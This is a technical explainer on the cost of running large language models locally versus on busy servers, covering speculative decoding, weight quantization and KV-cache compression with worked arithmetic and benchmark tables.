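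Huang's point about memory may also become more important as models grow. V4.1-Flash, which replaced V4 Flash in September 2026, takes up about 510 gigabytes, three times as much as its predecessor, according to Yotta Labs (2026). That leaves almost no working space on a 512-gigabyte Mac unless somebody compresses the model further. DwarfStar can run models that don't fit in memory by keeping the most-used experts there and fetching others from a solid-state drive. This lets a 128-gigabyte MacBook run V4 Pro, but so slowly that the documentation recommends it only for inspection and occasional work.

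### Borrowing or creating traffic

A small organization doesn't need heavy traffic of its own if it can buy tokens from a company that pools traffic from many customers. The hosting provider DeepInfra sells output from a later version of V4 Flash for 18 cents per million tokens (DeepInfra, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*). A Mac Studio generating 35.5 tokens per second around the clock would produce 92 million tokens in a month. DeepInfra would charge about $17 for that much output, plus charges for input. The owner of a desktop machine therefore has little chance of competing on cost per token.

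Hosting providers can also attract traffic comparable to a large developer's. Umans' *DeepSeek V4 Flash* reports that within a week of its release, the model was approaching 1.5 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to various hosts. That is about twice what DeepSeek processed on the day in 2025 for which it published figures, though several hosts may have shared the OpenRouter traffic.

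This is a good answer for a school or small firm that can send its data elsewhere, but it doesn't help the hospitals and government offices at the center of Huang's argument, which often can't.

Open-source software helps with the shortage of specialists. vLLM offers expert parallelism as a setting and reached 2,200 output tokens per second per chip with DeepSeek's model, compared with about 1,850 for DeepSeek's own system, although vLLM's test used the H200, which has more memory and faster access to it. DeepSeek originally built DeepInfer largely on vLLM, and according to *DeepInfer* (2026), vLLM runs V4.1-Flash on older NVIDIA chips and on AMD chips that DeepInfer doesn't support. SemiAnalysis found that engineers working on SGLang, another open-source program, made DeepSeek V4 more than 100 times faster on AMD hardware within 26 days, after a poor start.

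A hospital's IT staff can install much of what specialists elsewhere have built. DeepSeek has not released its code for managing caches and balancing load, saying that both are too closely tied to its internal systems, but it has described how they work. Traffic is harder to copy. A hospital that handles three requests at a time can run the same program as a large host, but it can batch only those three requests together.

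One person can create a small batch by running several agents at once. oMLX's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* reports that a Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes of memory ran one request at 35 tokens per second. Four requests together produced 78.8 tokens per second, or 2.25 times as many, but each slowed to about 20. The gain falls short of fourfold partly because different requests need different experts. In *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, a home user reports that three requests ran steadily at 22 tokens per second each, but that performance fluctuated badly with a fourth.

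The software also has to support this. The early version of DwarfStar that antirez describes processed simultaneous requests one at a time, so running more agents would not have raised its total output.

An organization that can tolerate delay can also run large batches without heavy traffic. A hospital whose staff never send more than a few requests at a time could still collect a day's records and have the model summarize them together overnight. The memory left for caches and the number of records would then limit the batch size.

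## Does speculative decoding help a single user more than a busy server?

Speculative decoding usually speeds up generation more for a single user than on a busy server. It does extra arithmetic so that the chip can read the model's parameters less often, and a chip serving one user has plenty of spare arithmetic capacity. The exceptions are servers handling long conversations, some sparse models, and services that promise fast answers. The hardware effect is the opposite of what Huang implies in claiming that the method is worthwhile only for very large providers, though the memory and setup it requires give the claim some support.

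### Guessing and checking

In speculative decoding, a drafter, often a much smaller model, predicts the next few tokens. The full model then checks them in parallel in one pass, the same way it processes the tokens of a prompt.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) developed the method in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) developed it independently in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. According to Chen and colleagues, checking a few tokens takes about as long as producing one because the chip reads the parameters and the KV cache once in either case. If the model is split across several chips, the messages between them are so short that a few more tokens hardly delay them.

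Suppose the drafter guesses four tokens and the full model rejects the third. The program keeps the first two, replaces the third and throws away the fourth, so the pass produces three tokens. If all four guesses are right, the pass produces five, because the full model has also calculated the probabilities for the token after them. Even if the first guess is wrong, the pass produces one token, as an ordinary pass would.

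### Why the output distribution stays the same

The acceptance rule keeps the text from becoming more like the drafter's own writing, as it would if the program kept every plausible guess. Let p be the probability the drafter assigned to a token and q the probability the full model assigns to it. The program accepts the guess with probability min(1, q/p). (Leviathan and colleagues use the same rule with the letters swapped.) After a rejection, the program draws a replacement from the tokens for which q is greater than p, with probability proportional to q − p.

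In this invented example, the next word has three possible values:

| Word | Drafter (p) | Full model (q) | Chance of accepting the guess | Drafted and accepted | Added as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2/3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| rainy | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| cold | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Speculative decoding produces each token with the same probability as the full model, whichever pair of models is used. If the drafter gives a token probability p and the full model gives it q, the chance of drafting and accepting that token is p × min(1, q/p), which equals the smaller of p and q. Replacements for rejected drafts add the rest, q minus that smaller number, so the total is always q. A poor drafter therefore makes generation slower without changing the output distribution.

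The guarantee covers probabilities, not exact words. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that answers sometimes differed from those of ordinary decoding even when the program always picked the most likely token. But the answers from ordinary decoding also changed with batch size, because of small rounding differences in the chip's arithmetic.

### How many tokens each pass produces

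The drafter in the example has an acceptance rate of 0.8, the sum of the "drafted and accepted" column. Assume that every guess has the same chance of acceptance, a, and that the drafter guesses k tokens at a time. A pass always produces one token. It produces a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on:

expected tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

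With a = 0.8 and k = 4, that comes to about 3.36 tokens. If each drafted token takes 5% as long as a full pass, the cycle takes 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2 times as long as an ordinary pass, so the speedup is 3.36 ÷ 1.2, or about 2.8. For the lone user of a 70-billion-parameter model on an H100, speed would rise from 48 to 134 tokens per second, and the rental cost would fall from $11.61 to about $4.14 per million tokens. Someone who owns the machine would get the same speedup, but their hardware bill wouldn't change much.

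Longer drafts soon add little, because a guessed token counts only if all the guesses before it were right. Drafting eight tokens instead of four would raise the speedup only to about 3.1 times.

A more accurate drafter can give a smaller speedup if it takes longer to run. Leviathan and colleagues tested several drafters with an 11-billion-parameter translation model, one request at a time. The model accepted 75% of the guesses from a 77-million-parameter drafter, which took 2% as long as the full model per token, and the speedup was 3.4x. With an 800-million-parameter drafter, acceptance rose to 82%, but the drafter took 11% as long as the full model and the speedup fell to 1.7x. Chen and colleagues paired the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with a 4-billion-parameter drafter and measured speedups of 1.9x on summaries and 2.5x on code. The code result was faster than the chips' memory bandwidth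 would have allowed with ordinary decoding.

### What happens as the batch fills

With four-token drafts, the full model processes five positions to produce an average of 3.36 tokens. This takes about 50% more arithmetic per token than decoding without drafts, not counting the drafter's own work. The extra arithmetic doesn't slow a lone user, but on a full server it takes capacity from other customers.

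The next table applies this to the H100 example, where decode becomes compute-bound at 295 requests. Speculative decoding checks several positions per request at once, so it reaches that limit with fewer requests. The figures still assume the 80% acceptance rate and 5% drafting overhead, and they leave out the KV cache.

| Users | Speedup with four-token drafts | Speedup with one-token drafts |
|---|---|---|
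| 1 | 2.80 | 1.71 |
| 64 | 2.62 | 1.71 |
| 128 | 1.42 | 1.71 |
| 256 | 0.74 | 1.01 |
| 295 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Speculative decoding with four-token drafts no longer speeds up a server once it has about 187 users. The server can shorten its drafts as it gets busier, but at a full batch even drafting one token per pass slows it down, so speculation is best turned off.

### Where the guesses come from

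Drafters differ in how much training they need and who has to do it.

| Drafter | How it guesses | Who trains it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate small model | Writes ahead by itself | Often the full model's developer, as a smaller member of the same family |
| EAGLE-3 head | A small added network reads the full model's internal state | Anyone with the skill and computing power, separately for each full model |
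| Multi-token prediction | Extra parts of the full model predict further ahead | The developer, during the model's own training |
| Text lookup | Copies what followed the same words earlier in the prompt or answer | Nobody |

A separate drafter normally needs the same vocabulary as the full model. If the full model's developer hasn't released a suitable drafter, someone has to make one by compressing the full model or training a small model from scratch.

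Multi-token prediction is convenient for people who download a model, but it depends on which prediction modules the developer releases. The published weights of GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model with 106 billion parameters, include only the first module, which software has to reuse for later tokens. Liu and colleagues found that on a set of hard science questions, the acceptance rate fell from 92% for the first guess to 38% for the third. The speedup was still between 1.3x and 1.8x.

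Text lookup works well for code edits because they repeat much of the original file. In Liu and colleagues' tests of two models with about 8 billion parameters, it beat both EAGLE and EAGLE-3 on these tasks. It also did well on long reasoning, where a model often repeats the same variables and phrases. Qwen3-8B ran 1.50 to 1.58 times as fast with lookup and 1.64 to 1.80 times as fast with EAGLE-3. On most other work, lookup was the weakest method.

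### Measured speedups

Much of the early evidence came from research prototypes handling one request at a time. Liu and colleagues instead used the production software vLLM and SGLang on H100s. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested a coding agent in vLLM.

| Test | Speedup with one request | Speedup with more requests |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B, EAGLE, school math | 1.73 | 1.21 at 128 |
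| Liu and colleagues: Llama 3 70B, EAGLE, chat | 1.96 | 1.72 at 32 |
| Liu and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, 21 guesses in a branching tree, school math | 1.85 | below 1 at 64 |
| *AgentSpec*: Qwen3-8B, EAGLE-3, coding agent | over 2.5 | below 1 above 32 |

The tree in the third row lets the full model check several alternative continuations at once. The model accepted more tokens per pass with the tree than with a chain of three guesses, but it rejected over 90% of the tokens it checked. With one request, the wasted checking added little time, and the tree gave a speedup of 1.85, compared with 1.65 for the chain. At 64 requests, the tree was slower than ordinary decoding on every task, while the chain still helped.

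*JS²* (2026) compared the RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, with the A100, an older data-center chip. On both, the speedup from speculative decoding shrank as batches grew and eventually became a slowdown. The slowdown began at smaller batches on the less powerful chip. At high loads, even one-token drafts could make generation slower. Someone chatting alone with a model on a 4090 stays far from that point, but someone running many agents at once could reach it.

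Speculative decoding helped a single user more than a busy server in all the tests, but the break-even batch size varied. One reason is that, according to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the speedup also depends on the model, the drafter, the software version, the task, the randomness of the sampling, and the lengths of the context and the answer. A threshold of 32 requests for one coding agent is therefore a poor guide to another server.

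More hardware can raise the single-user speedup further. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) uses separate chips for drafting and reports an average speed almost five times that of ordinary decoding, with the largest gains at small batches. The need for separate chips makes the method better suited to a company selling very fast answers than to a hobbyist with one graphics card.

### Long conversations and sparse models

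The H100 calculation left out the KV cache, and including it can change the result for a busy server. The server has to read each user's cache separately, but it can use one read for all the positions in a check, because they belong to the same user's text.

In *MagicDec*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculated that, for Llama 3.1 8B on eight A100s, the effect of batch size on the speedup changes at about 4,000 tokens of context. With shorter contexts, the speedup falls as the batch grows, but with longer ones it can rise, because reading the caches takes so long that the chips stay memory-bound. In long-context tests with batches between 32 and 256, they reached speedups of up to 2.51 times.

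The drafter has to avoid the same bottleneck. An ordinary small model keeps its own full cache for every user, which can take up a large share of the memory when batches are large. *MagicDec* has the full model draft for itself using a shortened cache, which in one setup holds 512 tokens per user. The model still checks the draft using the whole cache, so the output distribution doesn't change. Coding agents and document services often have contexts long enough for this exception to apply, so it matters to busy providers.

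Mixture-of-experts models are the second exception, because checking a draft adds proportionally more parameter reading for a single user than for a busy server. Checking five positions with a dense model requires reading the same parameters as producing one token, but in a mixture-of-experts model each position may need different experts. If DeepSeek-V3 chose its experts at random, a five-position check for one user would read about 38 experts per layer instead of eight. With 64 requests, checking drafts would raise the number only from about 222 to 256.

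In *MoESD*, Zongle Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) predicted from this that the speedup on sparse models would first rise with batch size and then fall. Their tests confirmed the pattern on Qwen2-57B-A14B, which uses 14 billion of its 57 billion parameters per token, with a peak speedup of 2.29 times at a moderate batch size. They also found that sparser models should benefit over a wider range of batch sizes, because each expert handles fewer tokens and leaves more computing capacity idle.

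In *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026) tested ten sparse models and found that many of the recent ones, which have lots of small experts, gained most at or near a batch size of one, contrary to the earlier prediction. Qwen2-57B-A14B and the older Mixtral still followed that prediction.

Part of the explanation is that neighboring tokens tend to use the same experts. Checking four positions in Kimi K2.5 used about 23 experts per layer, where random choice would have used 31. The rest is that the chip reads experts more efficiently than other layers. In Qwen3-30B on an H100, experts account for two-thirds of the parameters in use but only a third of the running time. A byte count predicted that a four-position check would take 1.96 times as long as an ordinary pass, but it took only 1.22 times as long. If 80% of drafted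 tokens were accepted and each took 5% as long to draft as an ordinary pass, the speedup would be 2.15 instead of the predicted 1.40.

These tests used data-center chips, and Ranjan and colleagues found that the causes varied even between the H100 and the newer B200. Results on a desktop machine with slower memory may be closer to what the byte count predicts, since the machine spends more of its time reading from memory. A home user of a large sparse model can therefore expect some benefit, but perhaps less than the H100 results suggest.

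### Servers that sell speed

Speculative decoding can also help a server by allowing larger batches, a gain that comparisons at a fixed batch size don't measure. Companies that sell fast answers run small batches. If speculative decoding makes each answer faster, they can fit more customers onto each chip and still deliver the promised speed.

In the H100 example, one chip can give a user at most 48 tokens per second with ordinary decoding. With four-token drafts, the same chip could serve about 87 users at 96 tokens per second each.

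SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 428B · Speculative Decoding* compares systems at equal speeds per user. The systems run the 428-billion-parameter model at 8-bit precision, with and without an EAGLE drafter.

| Chip | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second per chip, without → with | Cost per million tokens, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 63 | 1,299 → 3,329 | $0.50 → $0.20 |
| B300 | 105 | 565 → 1,188 | $1.15 → $0.55 |
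| H200 | 76 | 331 → 699 | $1.18 → $0.55 |
| H200 | 112 | 164 → 461 | $2.33 → $0.86 |

The drafter cut the cost per token by more than half in all four cases, nearly matching the lone user's ideal saving of 64%. So a busy server benefits when its customers pay for speed. Speculative decoding may not help a provider that runs full batches of short requests at the lowest possible price, or a training run that generates text in large batches. In *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found no gain or a loss with 128 requests per worker.

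### Does the method fail in modest deployments?

Huang objects that a small deployment generates too few tokens to justify the overhead of two models, so ordinary decoding is often faster and more reliable.

As an argument about hardware, this gets the effect of traffic backwards, because duplicated computation displaces the least other work when chips would otherwise be idle. Huang cites other papers for the claim but gives no measurements. *MagicDec*, by Sadhukhan and colleagues, cites one of those papers, by Su, Giannoula and Pekhimenko, as evidence that speculative decoding becomes inefficient with *large* batches.

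A typical hospital server would handle few requests at once, which puts it at the favorable end of the range. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (Kong, Shavit and colleagues, 2026) estimates the batch size on a real server using Little's law, under which the average number of requests in progress equals the arrival rate times the time each request takes. If a hospital gets one request a minute and each takes 20 seconds, the average is a third of a request. Even with 20 times that traffic, the average batch would be fewer than seven. Zongle Huang and colleagues suggest that a main use for speculative decoding on sparse models is private company chatbots, which handle tens of requests at a time.

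The extra memory that drafters use further supports Huang's case. When Liu and colleagues added a 0.6-billion-parameter drafter to Qwen3-8B at 16-bit precision, memory for parameters rose by only 7%, but the KV cache grew from 144 to 256 kibibytes per token because the drafter keeps its own cache. On a 24-gibibyte graphics card, that would reduce the room for conversation from roughly 64,000 tokens to 31,000, ignoring other uses of memory. An EAGLE-3 head would leave room for about 57,000, and text lookup takes no memory on the card. For the much larger Llama 3 70B, a separate drafter increased the cache by only 10%.

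Small models also gain less from a separate drafter, because the drafter is slow relative to the model it serves. On school math problems, Qwen3-8B accepted 81% of its drafter's guesses and Llama 3 70B accepted 75%. But a drafting step took an estimated 37.5% as long as a full pass for Qwen3-8B, compared with 12.5% for Llama 3 70B. With three-token drafts, the formula gives a speedup of about 1.4 times for Qwen3-8B and 2.0 times for Llama 3 70B. This puts people with modest hardware at a disadvantage, since they tend to run small models, though a different drafter can avoid most of it.

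The expertise required is harder to measure. Huang points out that staff have to choose the draft length, coordinate the caches and perhaps retrain the drafter. Parasail, a hosting provider, found that most of the ready-made EAGLE heads it tried seemed undertrained, and more often than not they slowed generation. A hospital's IT department could easily install one, see no improvement and not know why. Training a better head is also a fixed cost, which a large provider can spread over far more tokens.

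But many deployments require no training. Red Hat (2025), a software company, shows how to start Llama 3.3 70B in vLLM with a published EAGLE-3 head using a single command. Models with built-in multi-token prediction come with a drafter, and text lookup works without one. A small organization can time a few of its usual tasks with these options on and off, then keep the faster setting. This takes some care, but much less than running expert parallelism across dozens of chips.

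## Who gains from compressing weights and the KV cache?

Compressing a model's weights helps local users most, because it determines which models they can run. Compressing the KV cache does more for busy servers, which can then handle more conversations at once. Either kind of compression can make answers worse in ways that average scores don't always show.

### How weight quantization works

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16. To store weights in 4 bits, a program splits them into small groups, often of 32 or 128. For each group it records the smallest weight and a step size, then replaces every weight with a count of steps. With b bits per weight:

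step size = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ (2ᵇ − 1)

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. With 4 bits, the step between storable values is 0.05. A weight of 0.12 lies 8.4 steps above the smallest, so the program stores 8, which the chip later reads as 0.10. With 2 bits, the step is 0.25, and the chip reads the same weight as 0.20. Kurt (2026) explains in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* that each bit removed roughly quadruples the average squared error. Many 4-bit formats use an extra half bit per weight to store the step sizes.

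More careful methods run sample text through the model first. GPTQ uses this text to adjust the weights so that rounding errors partly cancel out, and AWQ uses it to protect the weights that affect the output most. Neither requires retraining, so anyone who has downloaded a model can compress it.

### What a local user gains

A model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter and 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, or 18 with the step sizes. The smaller version fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card and runs faster, because the chip has less to read for each token. On the Mac Studio from the earlier examples, the upper limit on speed rises from 13 tokens per second to about 45.

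Hospitals that must keep their data in-house have the same problem as home users. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that 4-bit weights cut Llama 3.1 70B's memory use from 148.2 to 53.6 gigabytes and its accuracy from 95.3% to 92.1%. Qwen3-30B-A3B's memory use fell from 61.8 to 20.5 gigabytes, and it lost only one point of accuracy. Llama's accuracy fell to 65.1% at 8 bits, even though using more bits should preserve more accuracy. The quantization scheme evidently matters as well as the number of bits, so a hospital needs to test the exact version it plans to use.

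The speedup can be much smaller than the saving in memory. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) measured only 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second with 4-bit weights, at batch sizes from 1 to 16. With a small model on a fast chip, reading weights is only part of the work in each step. A home computer with slower memory may get a speedup closer to the memory saving.

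### What a busy server gains

Most 4-bit formats compress only the weights. The chip converts them back to 16 bits before multiplying, so it does as much arithmetic as before. The next table applies the earlier formulas to a 70-billion-parameter model on an H100, which does 16-bit arithmetic at half its 8-bit speed. It leaves out the KV cache and the fact that the 16-bit model wouldn't fit on one chip.

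| Weights | Arithmetic | Tokens per second, one user | Tokens per second, full batch | Requests in a full batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 24 | 7,070 | 295 |
| 4-bit | 16-bit | 96 | 7,070 | 74 |
| 8-bit | 8-bit | 48 | 14,100 | 295 |

Compressing only the weights makes the model four times as fast for one user and no faster for a full server. Doing the arithmetic in 8 bits as well doubles the speed for both. A server with moderate traffic still gains from 4-bit weights, because it reaches its top throughput with 74 simultaneous requests instead of 295.

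Tests by Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) support this. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, they ran Llama 3.1 models on three kinds of NVIDIA chip. Four-bit weights were cheapest when requests came one at a time, and 8-bit weights with 8-bit arithmetic gave the highest throughput under continuous batching. They also point out that some formats designed for very low bit widths are inefficient for batches larger than one, so they are useful almost only to local users.

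Newer hardware narrows the difference. NVIDIA's B200 can do arithmetic directly in 4 bits, at about twice its 8-bit speed, so a full server that uses this format also gains. Weight-only compression frees memory on a full server too. On the 80-gigabyte H100, going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights increases the space for KV caches from 10 to about 40 gigabytes.

### How much quality is lost

Compressing a model to 8 bits usually loses almost no accuracy. On a set of difficult academic tests, Kurtić and colleagues found that 8-bit floating-point versions of Llama 3.1 kept at least 99.9% of the original score. The 4-bit versions kept 96% at 8 billion parameters, 97% at 70 billion and 99% at 405 billion.

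At 3 bits the results vary more. Kurt tested formats from llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, on Llama 3.1 8B. The average over five tests fell from 69.5 to between 65.5 and 68.8, depending on the variant. In the smallest variant, the score on school math fell from 77.6 to 68.3. At 2 bits, small models can stop working. *Any-Rate* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B solved 35–41% of school math problems at 3 bits and under 4% at 2 bits, with every method tested.

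*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same general pattern and suggests testing at 3 bits, where differences between tasks, methods and model sizes are clearest. Results from a 3-billion-parameter model don't show how quantization affects very large models, such as the DeepSeek V4 models that people run at home with 2-bit experts.

Compression can also make reasoning models write more before they answer. Lian and colleagues compared accuracy and output length across six reasoning tests.

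| Model | Method | Accuracy at 16 bits | Accuracy at 4 bits | Accuracy at 3 bits | Extra reasoning tokens, 4 bits | Extra reasoning tokens, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GPTQ | 72.5 | 71.6 | 67.1 | 12% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | AWQ | 72.5 | 73.2 | 45.7 | 8% | 276% |
| Qwen3-30B | GPTQ | 74.8 | 74.6 | 74.7 | 4% | 19% |
| Qwen3-30B | AWQ | 74.8 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 14% | 33% |

Much of the extra text repeated earlier steps. On one test, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B produced each token faster than the original but took longer to finish, at 292 seconds compared with 285. This again puts people with modest hardware at a disadvantage. On a server, reasoning that was 10% longer cut throughput by about 15%. A hosting provider that charges by the token can pass some of that cost on to its customers.

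Better sample text reduces the damage from compression. When Qwen3-4B was compressed to 3 bits with GPTQ, switching the sample text from Wikipedia articles to worked math solutions raised accuracy from 28% to 65% and cut the average reasoning from 30,000 tokens to 12,000. Quantization-aware training, which lets the model adapt to rounding while it trains, reached 68% accuracy with 9,500 tokens, compared with 73% and 8,500 for the uncompressed model. This training costs more than most local users can afford, but a developer can do it once and release the compressed model to everybody.

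### How big the KV cache gets

In each layer, a language model turns every token into a key and a value, which are both lists of numbers. To write the next token, it compares a query, another such list, with all the earlier keys. The closer the match, the more the corresponding value counts. The model does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The cache holds the keys and values, so its size is:

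bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 2-byte numbers, the result is 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes per token. A request with 8,000 tokens needs 2.6 gigabytes. (The earlier H100 example fitted twice as many tokens into each gigabyte because it assumed one byte per number.)

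Suppose the H100 holds a 70-billion-parameter model with these dimensions, stored at 4 bits per weight, leaving 40 gigabytes for caches. The next table shows the ideal effect of shrinking the cache fourfold, ignoring the work of compressing and decompressing it.

| | Original cache | Cache a quarter the size |
|---|---|---|
| Requests of 8,000 tokens that fit | 15 | about 60 |
| Tokens per second, full server | 630 | 2,500 |
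| Tokens per second, one user with 8,000 tokens | 79 | 82 |
| Longest conversation for one user | 122,000 tokens | 488,000 tokens |

The server produces four times as many tokens for the same rent, without slowing any user down. The single user gets only 5% more speed, because reading the weights still takes most of the time, but they can have a conversation four times as long if the model supports it.

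A smaller cache can matter a lot on a small machine. On the 24-gigabyte card, the 32-billion-parameter model leaves about 6 gigabytes free. If the model has 64 layers and is otherwise like the example, that is enough for 23,000 tokens, or 92,000 with a cache a quarter the size. A coding agent that opens with a 25,000-token prompt would run only with the smaller cache.

### Savings that the developer has to build in

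The eight key-value heads in the example are already a form of compression. In the original design, multi-head attention, every query head has its own keys and values. Multi-query attention (MQA) shares one set among all the query heads in a layer. Grouped-query attention (GQA) is a compromise, in which each group of query heads shares a set. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads, so the three designs would compare as follows:

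| Design | Key-value heads | Cache per token | Requests of 8,000 tokens in 40 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 64 | 2.62 MB | 1 |
| GQA | 8 | 0.33 MB | 15 |
| MQA | 1 | 0.04 MB | 122 |

According to Gschwind, GQA does better than MQA on complex tasks, which helps explain why a developer might accept the larger cache. (How to score MQA as a training technique is a separate dispute.)

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek uses, stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer. The model can derive the keys and values for all its heads from that list. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, or about 0.07 megabytes per token at two bytes per number. That is about a fifth as much as in the GQA example, although DeepSeek-V3 has nearly ten times as many parameters.

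A developer can also limit how many earlier tokens some layers attend to. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, some layers use only the latest 128 tokens, so their part of the cache stops growing after 128 tokens.

Users can't simply switch these designs on. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (Agrawal and Mayer, 2026) leaves them out of its comparison because they typically require changes to the model or retraining. Local users are therefore left with the cache design the developer chose, but a developer that expects to serve many long conversations has a strong reason to make the cache small.

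### Storing the cache in fewer bits

Quantization also works on the cache and needs no retraining, but a few unusually large numbers can make the rounding coarser for all the others. In the keys, these large numbers tend to occupy the same positions in each token's vector, so KIVI gives each position its own scale. In the values, they tend to belong to particular tokens, so KIVI gives each token its own scale. It keeps the keys and values of the most recent tokens at full precision.

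*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each list of numbers by a random rotation, which spreads large values evenly across all positions. The same fixed set of rounding levels then works for any text. One version uses one extra bit per number to correct a bias in the comparison between queries and keys. The researchers prove that the squared error is at most about 2.7 times the theoretical minimum. On LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.06 both with the full cache and at 3.5 bits per number, and 49.44 at 2.5 bits.

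TurboQuant did less well on harder tests. *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* (Kurtić, Goin and Marques) used longer contexts, reasoning problems and models with 30 billion to over 200 billion parameters. The 4-bit version lost 1–4 points on most tests, and the 3-bit version lost up to 20 points on difficult math and coding. On a retrieval task with contexts up to 256,000 tokens, Qwen3-30B scored 45.8 with the full cache, 42.3 at 4 bits and 31.2 at 3 bits, with most of the loss at the longest lengths.

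TurboQuant's 4-bit version gave up to 3.4 times the cache capacity, but it also cut offline throughput on Llama 3.3 70B to 75% of normal, because the chip had to convert the cache back to 16 bits before using it. The ideal fourfold gain in the H100 example assumes that this conversion takes no time. The throughput tests also used fairly short prompts, of 256 to 4,096 tokens, so there was less cache reading to save.

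An ordinary 8-bit cache did better overall than TurboQuant. It doubled capacity with very little loss of accuracy, and the H100 can use 8-bit numbers directly. Compression helped most clearly when four H100s serving Llama 3.3 70B received a burst of requests. With an uncompressed cache, memory ran out and the slowest 1% of requests waited about 17 seconds or more for their first token. TurboQuant kept that figure under 3.5 seconds, and the 8-bit cache reduced it to about 1.3. AMD, which sells competing chips, reports that its own tuned version of TurboQuant raises throughput for long agent sessions because more of each session's cache stays in memory. This is a vendor's result for a favorable case, but the theory predicts the largest gain in that case.

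For a single user, the benefit of an 8-bit KV cache depends on the length of the conversation. *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* (Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues) timed Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 and found that the 8-bit cache was slightly slower below about 7,000 tokens and faster above that. Its fitted line implies about 21% more speed at 100,000 tokens. With eight requests at a time and prompts of around 20,000 tokens, the server produced 15% more output.

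They also found a serious fault in the existing software. In a test that hides one sentence in a text of 128,000 tokens, accuracy was 91% with the full cache and 13% with the 8-bit cache. The H100 lost precision when adding very long lists of numbers, and a software fix brought accuracy back to 89%. Anyone who tested only short prompts could easily have missed the problem.

### Dropping or skipping old tokens

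Eviction removes tokens from the cache instead of storing them less precisely. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. SnapKV uses the end of the prompt to estimate which earlier tokens matter, then deletes the rest before the model starts answering. Deleted tokens can't be recovered, so eviction can fail if a later question depends on them.

Other methods keep the whole cache but read only the parts that seem relevant to the current token. This saves reading time without freeing memory. It could speed up a long conversation for a local user, but it won't help if the conversation doesn't fit in memory.

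Eviction can be fast because it leaves fewer tokens to process. In Agrawal and Mayer's tests, SnapKV with a quarter of the cache matched the full cache's throughput on Llama 3.1 8B and exceeded it on a Mistral model. KIVI was somewhat slower than the full cache, and its 4-bit version shrank the cache by a factor of about 3.2 instead of 4 because it also stores scales and keeps recent tokens uncompressed. TurboQuant was much slower, though Agrawal and Mayer used a community implementation that didn't pack its numbers tightly.

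The effect on quality depended on the task. On questions that required facts from several documents, Llama scored 59.2 with SnapKV and 55.7 with the full cache, perhaps because SnapKV removed distracting text. On summaries, which draw on the whole document, SnapKV lowered the score from 27.2 to 23.0. KIVI's scores were close to the full cache's on both tasks.

Eviction lowers scores more on retrieval tests. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) tests Qwen3-8B on RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks, with only 4,000 tokens of text. SnapKV's score fell from 94.7 to 76.2 after it dropped half the cache, and to 54.9 after it dropped 90%. The paper's own method scored 93.6 and 71.7 at the same two levels, so better selection avoids most of the loss at 50% but still leaves a large loss at 90%.

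Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVDiagnosis*, compared both approaches on the same model, which scored 90.0 with the full cache.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| 4-bit cache | 89.3 |
| 2-bit cache | 14.6 |
| AdaKV, keeping a quarter of the tokens | 80.0 |
| TOVA, keeping a quarter of the tokens | 79.1 |
| StreamingLLM, keeping a quarter of the tokens | 33.3 |

The 4-bit cache uses about as much memory as keeping a quarter of the tokens at 16 bits, so at that size quantization was clearly safer than dropping tokens. The collapse at 2 bits may be specific to this model, since two others showed much less disturbance.

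Compression methods with nearly the same average score can also fail on different questions, as SnapKV and TOVA mostly did. In *RAVEL-KV*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested four compression methods at several settings on individual requests to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Quality fell by more than their tolerance of 0.10 in 16% of cases. They also trained a small program to predict these failures in advance, with moderate success.

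A busy provider could use such a program to leave risky requests uncompressed and still save memory on the rest. A local user with short conversations and spare memory has less reason to accept any risk, and Kurtić, Goin and Marques recommend leaving the cache at 16 bits in that case.

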